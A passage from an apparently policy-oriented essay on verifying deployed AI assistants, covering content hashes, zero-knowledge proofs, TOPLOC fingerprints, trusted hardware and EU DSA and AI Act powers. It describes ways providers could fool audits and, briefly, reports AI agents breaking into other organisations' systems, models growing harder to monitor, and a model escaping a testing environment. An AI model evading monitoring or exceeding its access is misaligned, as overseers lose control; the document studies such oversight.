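The 2025 incidents suggest how the triggers might work. The April update to GPT-4o changed answers on many subjects, so it could well have set off the drift trigger, which requires only new documentation. It would have set off the capability trigger only if the tests had covered sycophancy or the update had also changed a score they did cover. The February edit to Grok's prompt would have counted as a component change. In July, though, a faulty code update by xAI gave Grok old instructions, and the company may not have known it had anything to disclose until Grok was already praising Hitler. The incident was over in 16 hours, so even a one-day disclosure deadline would have been too late to warn users. A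 rule requiring advance approval would at least have applied before the update.

Providers can also tune their systems to pass fixed tests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving trusted testers a secret set. That would reduce the problem, but a provider can still recognise test traffic in other ways.

### Terms of service and a safe harbour for testers

The terms of service at six of the nine companies may restrict independent testing. Cohere explicitly forbids use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. A company could try to apply these clauses to benchmarks, but their effect on an academic auditor is uncertain.

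In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this type, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But a researcher whose work depends on an API account may not want to risk losing it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the Scorecard, is also the company with the explicit ban, so its terms prohibit users from checking its good documentation.

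Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith testing for research, auditing or public policy. Testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

If a safe harbour required testers to notify the provider before they began, the provider could watch for their accounts. If its "no commercial aim" condition ruled out paid work, professional audit firms would lose protection. Testers could ask more questions without fear of losing their accounts, but they would gain no new access and still couldn't link the answers to a safety report.

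### Content hashes

The simplest technical link is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model produces a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Hashing takes little computation, and a provider can publish a file's hash without revealing the file. If LMArena and Meta had each published the hash of the model they were describing, anyone could have seen on the first day that the hashes differed.

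Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies every deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an auditor who tests a version in March can request the same version in September. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies, and they cite Replicate as proof that the obstacle elsewhere is not technical.

The auditor still has to trust Replicate, because a customer can't calculate the hash of whatever is running on somebody else's server. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes the same objection to signed receipts, which come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A hash would be stronger evidence if a regulator could visit the data centre unannounced, copy the weights from a working server and compare their hash with the one in the safety report. Even then, the hash would cover only the files used to calculate it, so a provider that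 stores the system prompt elsewhere could rewrite the prompt without changing the hash.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the provider's claim about which model is answering. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a hypothetical official who questions a model through an API to find out whether it produces illegal content. The company could cheat by sending answers from a safer model, and the official can't inspect the weights because they are a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them.

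The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, and the company can't swap them later without being caught. The official then sends a question, and the company returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The official's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer.

This check is much faster than repeating the model's calculations. In a toy version, the company claims that 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 6 = 31. After the company has fixed its claims, the official picks two random numbers, multiplies the error in each claim by one of them, and adds the results. The claims pass if the sum is zero. Here the errors are 0 and 1, so the sum is zero only if the second random number is zero. With two billion numbers to choose from, the company has a one in two billion chance of passing.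 Real systems apply this to all the multiplications in a language model, using far more possible numbers. A further protocol lets the official check the sum without working out each error.

Sun and colleagues needed 986 seconds to make the one-time commitment for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Each proof then took 803 seconds to make and about four seconds to check. Newer systems are much faster, as *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) shows in a comparison of Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve. The two systems ran on different hardware, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

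| System | Model | Text in one proof | Time to make the proof | Size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

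FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof also checks only one token of the answer, and it doesn't check the random sampling that selects tokens. Sable checks every token, including the sampling and the point where the answer stops. But its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

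Generating proofs is still slow compared with ordinary use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the published systems take roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The two that reported a baseline were between ten and a thousand times slower than running the model without a proof. When the same study reran zkLLM, a full proof took about 25 minutes, nearly twice as long as Sun and colleagues had reported, though the rerun used different hardware and a revised version of the software.

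A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If a chatbot received a billion requests of that length a day, proving every answer would cost $64 million a day. Proving 1,000 answers for an audit would cost $64, and one graphics processor (GPU) could do it in about 26 hours. Proofs for a larger model would cost more, but cost is no longer a serious obstacle to a modest audit.

The regulator should request these proofs only after receiving the answers. If the company knew in advance which questions would need a proof, it could use the approved model for those and a cheaper model for the rest. Users could also save their answers and pass some to the regulator, which would then request proofs for conversations the company had no reason to treat as tests.

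A bigger difficulty is that proofs work with whole numbers, while commercial systems use rounded decimals, which can differ slightly from one run to the next. Sable therefore proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. The provider has to serve that version to its users, because if it served the original, it would sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. On one test, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. On two of the newer Qwen3 models, however, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge exam and a maths test.

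Checking only a sample of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider needs about six milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate results for one answer from a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The provider then reveals a few of these results for the regulator to check. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on assumptions about how different models behave as well as on cryptography.

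Song also uses sampling, and tries to cover the commercial system as it actually runs. The provider commits to its hidden instructions and its rules for choosing words as well as its weights, and the model keeps using ordinary decimals. Under the default settings, though, the provider could skip almost half of the calculations, or replace almost half of the words, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% requires more samples, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is still far from use on a leading assistant.

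### TOPLOC's fingerprints

If the checker already has the weights, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that needs much less computation. The provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as the model writes. This fingerprint is a locality-sensitive hash, which stays similar when the numbers it summarises are similar. An ordinary hash would change completely because of the tiny rounding differences between two GPUs.

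After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them, with their positions, into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker later runs the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. The checker compares its 128 values with those in the fingerprint and rejects the answer if more than 38 differ in their rough size, or if the finer differences are too large on average.

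In the tests, honest providers with different hardware and software had at most 28 such mismatches. Secretly adding a short instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67. TOPLOC also caught every substituted model and raised no false alarms. It is one of the few methods that can detect a hidden instruction, although Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light extra training to be harder to catch.

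A provider can cheat by having a small model write the answer and then running the text through the large model to make the fingerprint. The fingerprint would match even though the large model didn't write the answer.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC in practice, to train a language model with help from untrusted contributors' computers. Checking the contributors' work was up to 100 times faster than producing it, and checking only a random sample saved more time. Contributors received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, without knowing which pieces would be checked.

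A regulator could copy this arrangement only if it had the weights, the system prompt and the model's other inputs, including the user's stored memories. That is realistic for an open-weight model at a commercial host. For ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to hand over the weights, which are a valuable trade secret, and its users' private conversations.

### Trusted hardware with a public software log

Apple uses special chips to prove which software its AI servers are running. When a request needs a larger model than an iPhone can run, the phone sends it to a system called Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records a hash of every software release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can look for faults.

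When a server starts, its security chip checks the software and produces an attestation, a signed statement of what is running. The iPhone compares the attestation with the public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed there can read it.

Apple's approach protects every request automatically, while an audit covers only a sample. It also makes it difficult to give one person a different system, because the company that routes the requests doesn't know whose they are and so can't easily send a regulator's questions to a specially prepared server. Apple also doesn't need to prove that every multiplication was done correctly. The main drawbacks are the need for custom servers and a specially built operating system, and the loss of many ordinary tools for finding faults.

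The main weakness is that this approach requires trust in the manufacturer. Apple designs the chips, signs the software and runs the service, though an outside observer monitors part of the process that prepares the servers. Song adds that attestation depends on the chip maker's secret keys and on protection against physical attacks, and that existing methods do not cover some AI chips designed by Google and Amazon. Researchers may also have to wait up to 90 days to inspect software that is already in use.

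Under Apple's privacy rules, its servers delete each request after answering it and have no general logging system. Someone who receives a dangerous answer may be able to show that it came from listed software, but Apple would have no copy of the conversation to give a regulator.

Anthropic is also studying trusted hardware. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design, developed with the security company Pattern Labs, in which only servers that can "prove themselves trustworthy" can read encrypted data. One of the design's main purposes is to protect the model's weights from theft. To use such a system for audits, Anthropic would also have to let outsiders check which model and instructions the servers had loaded, and link that record to a safety report.

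### What a valid proof would have shown about Grok

If xAI had used a system like Song's in July 2025, Grok's hidden instructions would have been part of the public commitment. The faulty code update would have made the proofs fail or forced xAI to publish a new commitment. Either way, outsiders would have learned that something had changed before most users noticed. They would not have learned what the new instructions said, because the commitment keeps them secret. If xAI had published a new commitment, the responses in which Grok praised Hitler would still have had valid proofs.

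Proofs also don't show whether a web page is reliable. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information from outside tools. When Copilot relied on a 2006 article about a vaccine trial, a proof could have confirmed that the model received the article and produced the answer from it, but someone would still have had to notice the article's date.

A link to a safety report is also only as useful as the tests in the report. Even if OpenAI had proved that it was serving the GPT-4o it had tested in April 2025, the linked results wouldn't have covered sycophancy.

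## The EU Digital Services Act applied to Grok and ChatGPT

A proof can show which system is running, but not what the provider knew about its risks or why the provider changed it. To find that out, a regulator usually needs legal power over the company. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), published in October 2022 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), gives regulators several such powers. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

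X, the social network that offers Grok to its users, is one of the designated services. ChatGPT became one on 31 August 2026.

### What each power can reach

Much of the Act relies on the company to assess and reduce its own risks. Article 34 requires it to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, including risks to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. It must also do this before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it found, for example by testing and changing its algorithms.

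Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who can't have sold it related services in the previous 12 months. The auditor can enter the company's premises, see all relevant data and question staff. The audit opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

Other articles let regulators and researchers ask for information the company did not choose to report. The Act doesn't mention system prompts or chatbot memory, so the table applies the Act's general terms to assistants.

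| Article | Power or duty | Hidden parts it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yearly risk assessment | Retrieval, user context and major updates, as the company describes them |
| 35 | Reducing the risks found | Updates that the company makes for safety reasons, such as a new filter |
| 37 | Yearly independent audit | Retrieval, user context and updates, if the company kept records of them |
| 40(1) and 40(3) | Regulators' requests for data and explanations of algorithms | Retrieval and user context, such as how the system ranks pages and uses memories |
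| 40(4) | Vetted researchers' requests for internal data | User context and updates, such as what people saw and how the company tested new features |
| 67 | The Commission's requests for information | Any of the three, if the Commission knows what to ask |
| 69 | Inspections of premises, records and IT systems | Mainly updates, including who approved them and why |
| 72 | Access to databases and algorithms, and orders to keep documents | Any of the three, including old versions that the company might otherwise delete |

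Under the text that the Council of the EU adopted, the Commission can use Articles 67, 69 and 72 even before it opens a formal case. A company that gives misleading information or refuses an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its turnover.

If these powers had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, the Commission could have demanded OpenAI's test results for the GPT-4o update and its internal messages about sycophancy. The Commission would first have needed a reason to ask, but the user complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw the update would probably have given it one. The Digital Services Act also concerns services more than the models inside them, which the EU can inspect under a separate law, the AI Act.

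### X's risk reports and the Grok investigation

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs to undress real people, including children. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. A similar order in January 2025 covered changes to X's recommendation algorithms. The Grok order is broad enough to include system prompts, filter settings and records of the 2025 prompt incidents, if X still had them. The order only requires X to keep these records, so the Commission must use its other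 powers to read them.

The Commission opened a formal investigation into the images on 26 January, after it had issued the order. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before launching Grok functions with a critical impact. At the same time, the Commission extended a case about X's recommendations that it had opened in December 2023.

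Google did file such a report before launching AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. A regulator can therefore learn of a new function before the public uses it, as long as the company accepts that the duty applies.

Vergnolle concluded that the law did not allow X to leave Grok out, although X could argue that Grok is a separate product because xAI develops it and people can also use it outside the social network. Grok comes in three variants, and in Vergnolle's analysis it is either part of X's service or one of the "related systems" that Article 34 also covers.

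In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a "low risk item" because it considered its controls sufficient. X also answered a Commission request for information about Grok, which followed concerns about Holocaust denial in Grok's output. Outsiders seldom get to read such answers. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which studied the Commission's requests to X, found the enforcement process "substantially opaque" because so few of the legal documents are public.

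In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct violations of the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Grok case was still open on 31 August, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). On 3 December Vergnolle wrote that its outcome was still to come, and mentioned no preliminary findings, in which the Commission sets out its objections and to which the company can reply. The order to keep Grok's records will expire four weeks after that date unless the Commission extends it.

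The Commission can act before reaching a final decision. It may impose temporary measures if X makes no significant changes, or accept binding commitments from X (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Article 70 allows temporary measures only when the case is urgent and there is initial evidence of a violation.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

Under the Act, a service counts as a search engine if it lets people search more or less the whole web, whatever form the results take. ChatGPT can answer from its training or search the web. The Commission therefore called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", in a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that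 OpenAI did not contest this description.

The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this might have helped OpenAI avoid liability. Platforms get legal protection because their users write the content, whereas ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model.

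The Commission took a long time to designate ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported 120 million monthly users in October 2025, and the Commission hoped to decide by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. When the Commission decided in August, OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

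The law gives a newly designated service four months to prepare. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* puts the deadline in January 2027, although Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November. Going by the Commission's date, the duties will start about 15 months after OpenAI announced that it was over the threshold.

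### Does the Act cover chat without search?

According to PYMNTS, a spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI's user figures count only people who use ChatGPT for search. It is unclear whether the new duties apply to the many conversations that involve no search. In Stan's example, the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the local candidates in an election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

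Some lawyers doubted that the search category suited a chatbot. Before the designation, Joan Barata, a specialist in platform law, told Tech Policy Press that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search. Barata wanted the law to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that write elaborate answers, even when those answers begin with a search.

Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ordinary chat could be one of these systems. Even if it isn't, they think OpenAI will have to examine how it designs and trains its model, because this affects which sources ChatGPT selects and cites. The designation also lets the Commission investigate "any related system" where applicable, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations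 under DSA* (2026).

A narrower reading has a precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messaging. But people can use Snapchat's messages without its public posts, whereas ChatGPT mixes search and chat in one conversation. Users no longer need to select a search mode, because ChatGPT can start a web search automatically.

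Under the narrow reading, two people could ask the same question about an election and only one would get an answer that the Act covers. The other answer would come from the model's training and would be more likely to be out of date. A long conversation with a suicidal teenager might never involve a search and so fall outside the Act, although Article 34 requires providers to assess risks to minors and to mental well-being. The broad reading better fits how ChatGPT works, but the Commission has not yet applied it. If the Commission decides that Grok is a related system of X, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that chat is unrelated to search.

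Article 38 requires at least one option without profiling for each system that recommends content. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory counts as profiling and that a switch to turn it off might be enough to comply. With memory off, ChatGPT would still use what a person had revealed earlier in the same conversation. An auditor could test this mode more easily because a new account would differ little from a real user's, but the results would apply only to people who turn memory off.

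Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026, and advertisers can supply "context hints" about the conversations in which they want to appear. Publishing the hints would show whether a company can advertise to people describing symptoms. OpenAI might object that the Act requires this information only for ads aimed at groups of people, and that the hints describe conversations.

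### AlgorithmWatch's request for Google's data

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch searched Google for information about the German government. Several AI Overviews said that Olaf Scholz was still chancellor, although Google claimed not to show Overviews on news or political topics. When AlgorithmWatch tested again, Overviews appeared less often on political topics. AlgorithmWatch had complained to the German regulator in the meantime, but *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group could not tell whether the complaint had caused the change.

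On 30 October 2025, AlgorithmWatch requested internal Google data under Article 40(4) to find out how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. It fears that newspapers and other reliable sources will lose the visitors who fund their work.

AlgorithmWatch had to send this request through a national regulator rather than directly to Google. The regulator checks that researchers are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study a systemic risk in the EU. The German regulator makes a first assessment, and the regulator in Ireland, where Google has its EU base, makes the final decision. If the request goes ahead, Google has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger its security or trade secrets. The Irish regulator then has 15 days to decide, although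 mediation can extend this.

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), commercial concerns should not lead to automatic refusal of a researcher's request for data. They may instead lead to stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyse the data in a secure system without taking a copy. Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, and researchers can request data that is not listed.

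The rules on vetted access took effect 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch filed its first request on 17 February 2024, the original start date, to study chatbots before that June's European elections. It could not use the procedure until more than a year after the elections. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews.

The figures AlgorithmWatch requested would show how Overviews affect websites, but not why Google showed fewer of them for politics. A different request might explain this, because the regulation lists the results of A/B tests and the changelogs of content moderation systems among the data researchers can ask for. It also lists individual histories of what people saw and the data companies use to personalise recommendations. From January 2027, researchers could request similar records from OpenAI, which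 would give them some of the user context that a test account lacks.

### Scope, timing and private chats

X's reports show how much depends on the company's choice of what to assess. An auditor who believed Grok belonged in the assessment could issue a negative opinion. X would then have a month to adopt the recommended changes or justify not doing so.

The Commission can also challenge a company's assessment, but this takes years. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the scams were, and the risk stayed largely the same through its first four annual reports. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive around September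 2028.

A yearly audit comes too late to stop a fault that lasts for hours or days. The company has up to three months after receiving the audit report to publish it. The audit covers a whole period, so the auditor can examine a past incident, but only if the company kept records of it. The Act requires companies to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but it has no similar general rule for keeping every prompt edit or answer.

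The duty to assess critical functions before launch could catch some changes earlier. Grok's image editing would be a strong candidate for such an assessment, but a company could easily treat a new line in a system prompt as routine maintenance. The duty works worst when a company misjudges its own change. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it would probably not have considered a special assessment necessary.

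Private conversations are also hard for researchers to access. Article 40(12) lets researchers without vetted status, including those at non-profits, collect data that is publicly accessible on a service. On X, this could include Grok's public replies to posts. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so researchers would need to use the slower process for vetted access and strictly protect personal data.

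Vetted researchers can't get data that a platform hasn't kept. Olaizola Rosenblat raises this problem for gaming platforms, where much of the voice and text chat disappears. With ChatGPT, it could affect deleted conversations and web pages that the model read but did not cite. Under Article 72, the Commission could order OpenAI to keep such pages if it needed them to check compliance, but it could not recover pages that OpenAI had already discarded.

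## The EU's power to inspect models, and proposals for auditors inside companies

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand access to the models inside services such as X and ChatGPT and to test them. This access can include the models' weights (Wₜ in the formula).

### Who can order an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for either of two reasons. The Office can check whether a provider is obeying the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. It doesn't have to request documents before investigating these risks. In both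 cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A lawyer told Stan that blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself, so a provider could be fined even if its model was safe.

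### What the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the practical rules. The European Commission can ask for access to the API, the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the "system state" while interacting with the model. It can demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

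Some of these rules address problems that outside testers have faced. The Commission can set a minimum speed for its access, so it could finish in a few hours a test that would take outsiders weeks in the chat apps. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of its tests, so the provider can't easily learn the questions and prepare for them. The Commission would then have to keep a full record itself, or nobody could check its results.

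With access to the hosting infrastructure, the Commission could also compare hashes to check that the servers handling public requests hold the same weights as the model it tested.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can hire them through an open call or a tender, or choose members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would be hard to apply, since many people who know how to test these models learned by working with the companies that make them.

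Providers can object in writing to an expert's independence and ask for more time. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the Commission's evidence under confidentiality terms. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

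### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission had been seeking access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the new powers took effect. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed" once they did, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI voluntarily offered access to one of its models. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after months of requests, Stan reports. Both companies acted before the Commission could compel them, though the approaching deadline may have helped.

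The European Commission still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when these are not enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

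The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

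All of these steps involve written questions. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to make sure that evaluations followed. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify those statements.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts, also raised by the incidents, about whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model that escapes from a company's testing environment. If it doesn't, the Commission might have the power to evaluate a model only after the provider has put it on the market.

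### Does the power cover prompts, memory and web search?

Article 92 concerns the model, but the prompt, the stored memories about the user and the search function belong to the deployed system. Evaluating Grok's weights alone, for example, would not have revealed the old instructions that led it to praise Hitler in July 2025.

The regulation's wording lets the Commission argue that it could have asked for them. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the term could include the system prompt and the memories loaded for a conversation. The infrastructure hosting the model might also hold the software that assembles the prompt.

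A provider could reply that the regulation requires access to the "elements of the general-purpose AI model", and a web index or a database of users' memories is hard to describe as one. The regulation also can't extend the Commission's power beyond models, because it only sets out how Article 92 works in practice. Until the Commission demands such access and a court rules on it, both readings are possible.

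### The 2026 powers over whole systems

The EU made this dispute less important in 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone now supervises an AI system under the Act if the same company or group of companies built both the system and its model. It also supervises systems that are part of a platform or search engine classed as very large under the Digital Services Act. The same-company rule has exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and the courts.

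Applied to some familiar products, the rules would work as follows.

| Assistant | Why it falls to this supervisor | Supervisor of the system |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI built the model and the system, and ChatGPT is a designated search engine | AI Office |
| Claude | Anthropic built the model and the system | AI Office |
| Grok on X | It is built into a designated platform | AI Office |
| Copilot in Bing | It is built into a designated search engine | AI Office |
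| An airline's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model | Different companies built the model and the system | National authority |

If a national authority investigating a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, cannot get information about the model inside it, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This is a practical way to examine a product that no single company fully controls, because the authority would have the system's prompt and documents from one company and facts about the model from another.

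The AI Office can order companies to give access to the systems it supervises, explain how those systems work and keep any data needed to check compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Its officials can also enter the companies' premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers cover a system's hidden instructions, filters, routing and memory, whether or not those count as part of the model. They have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

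The official text on EUR-Lex allows the AI Office to charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty, so the public would learn more from them than it usually does from requests for information.

The AI Office can use these powers only to enforce duties in the AI Act, and few of those duties apply to an ordinary chat assistant. The assistant must tell people that they are talking to an AI, but nothing in the Act requires its answers about elections to be accurate. Most of the detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, and the earliest of those duties, including the duty to keep logs, start on 2 December 2027. If Copilot again named the wrong candidates in a German state election, the AI Office probably could not use the Act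 to demand its search records.

The AI Office's position on Grok's image editing is stronger. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if this is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. To decide whether X's safeguards are reasonable, the AI Office would have to examine those hidden layers. The ban came too late for the images that led to the Commission's investigation of X in January, but it would apply if users could still make similar ones.

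Regulators can't easily use the two EU laws together. The AI Act's recitals say that for a very large platform, the company's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act should be the first place to look. Regulators may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If Commission staff had obtained Grok's old prompts in the Digital Services Act case, they would need X's consent to use them in an AI Act case. Without it, the AI Office would have to request the prompts again.

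The inspection power also stops at the EU's borders. OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their engineering in the United States, so officials who entered a European office might find few of the people who write prompts or approve updates. They could inspect some records remotely, but they couldn't observe the American engineering teams in person.

### How much access an auditor needs

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Casper and colleagues argue that inputs and outputs are not enough for a rigorous audit, because auditors can then find only the failures that their own questions trigger. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further to find out whether its refusals normally hide a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues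 also want auditors to see documents, code and internal test results, since these can reveal causes of failures that the model's answers cannot.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) say that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access lets auditors observe what the system does, regardless of what the company says in its documents. It also protects trade secrets and personal data better than deeper access does, and auditors can use similar methods on very different systems. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a company complies with a rule, and compare the process to a legal case in which evidence must be strong enough to support a finding.

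Suppose a provider claims that at most 1% of its answers to teenagers about dieting are harmful. An auditor asks 300 questions from teenage test accounts and gets nine harmful answers. If the claim were true, the auditor would expect no more than three, and the chance of getting nine or more would be about 0.4%. This is strong evidence against the claim, at least for new accounts, and the auditor got it without access to the model's weights. It would also give a regulator a good reason to demand deeper access to find the cause.

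The two positions are compatible, because Cen and Alur describe a minimum level of access and Casper and colleagues object to audits that have only that minimum. The difference between them matters when a law offers only one type of access. Each type has weaknesses for auditing an assistant that depends on live context.

Black-box testing of the public app covers all the layers at once, including the real prompt, filters and web search, but only for the auditor's account on the day of the test.

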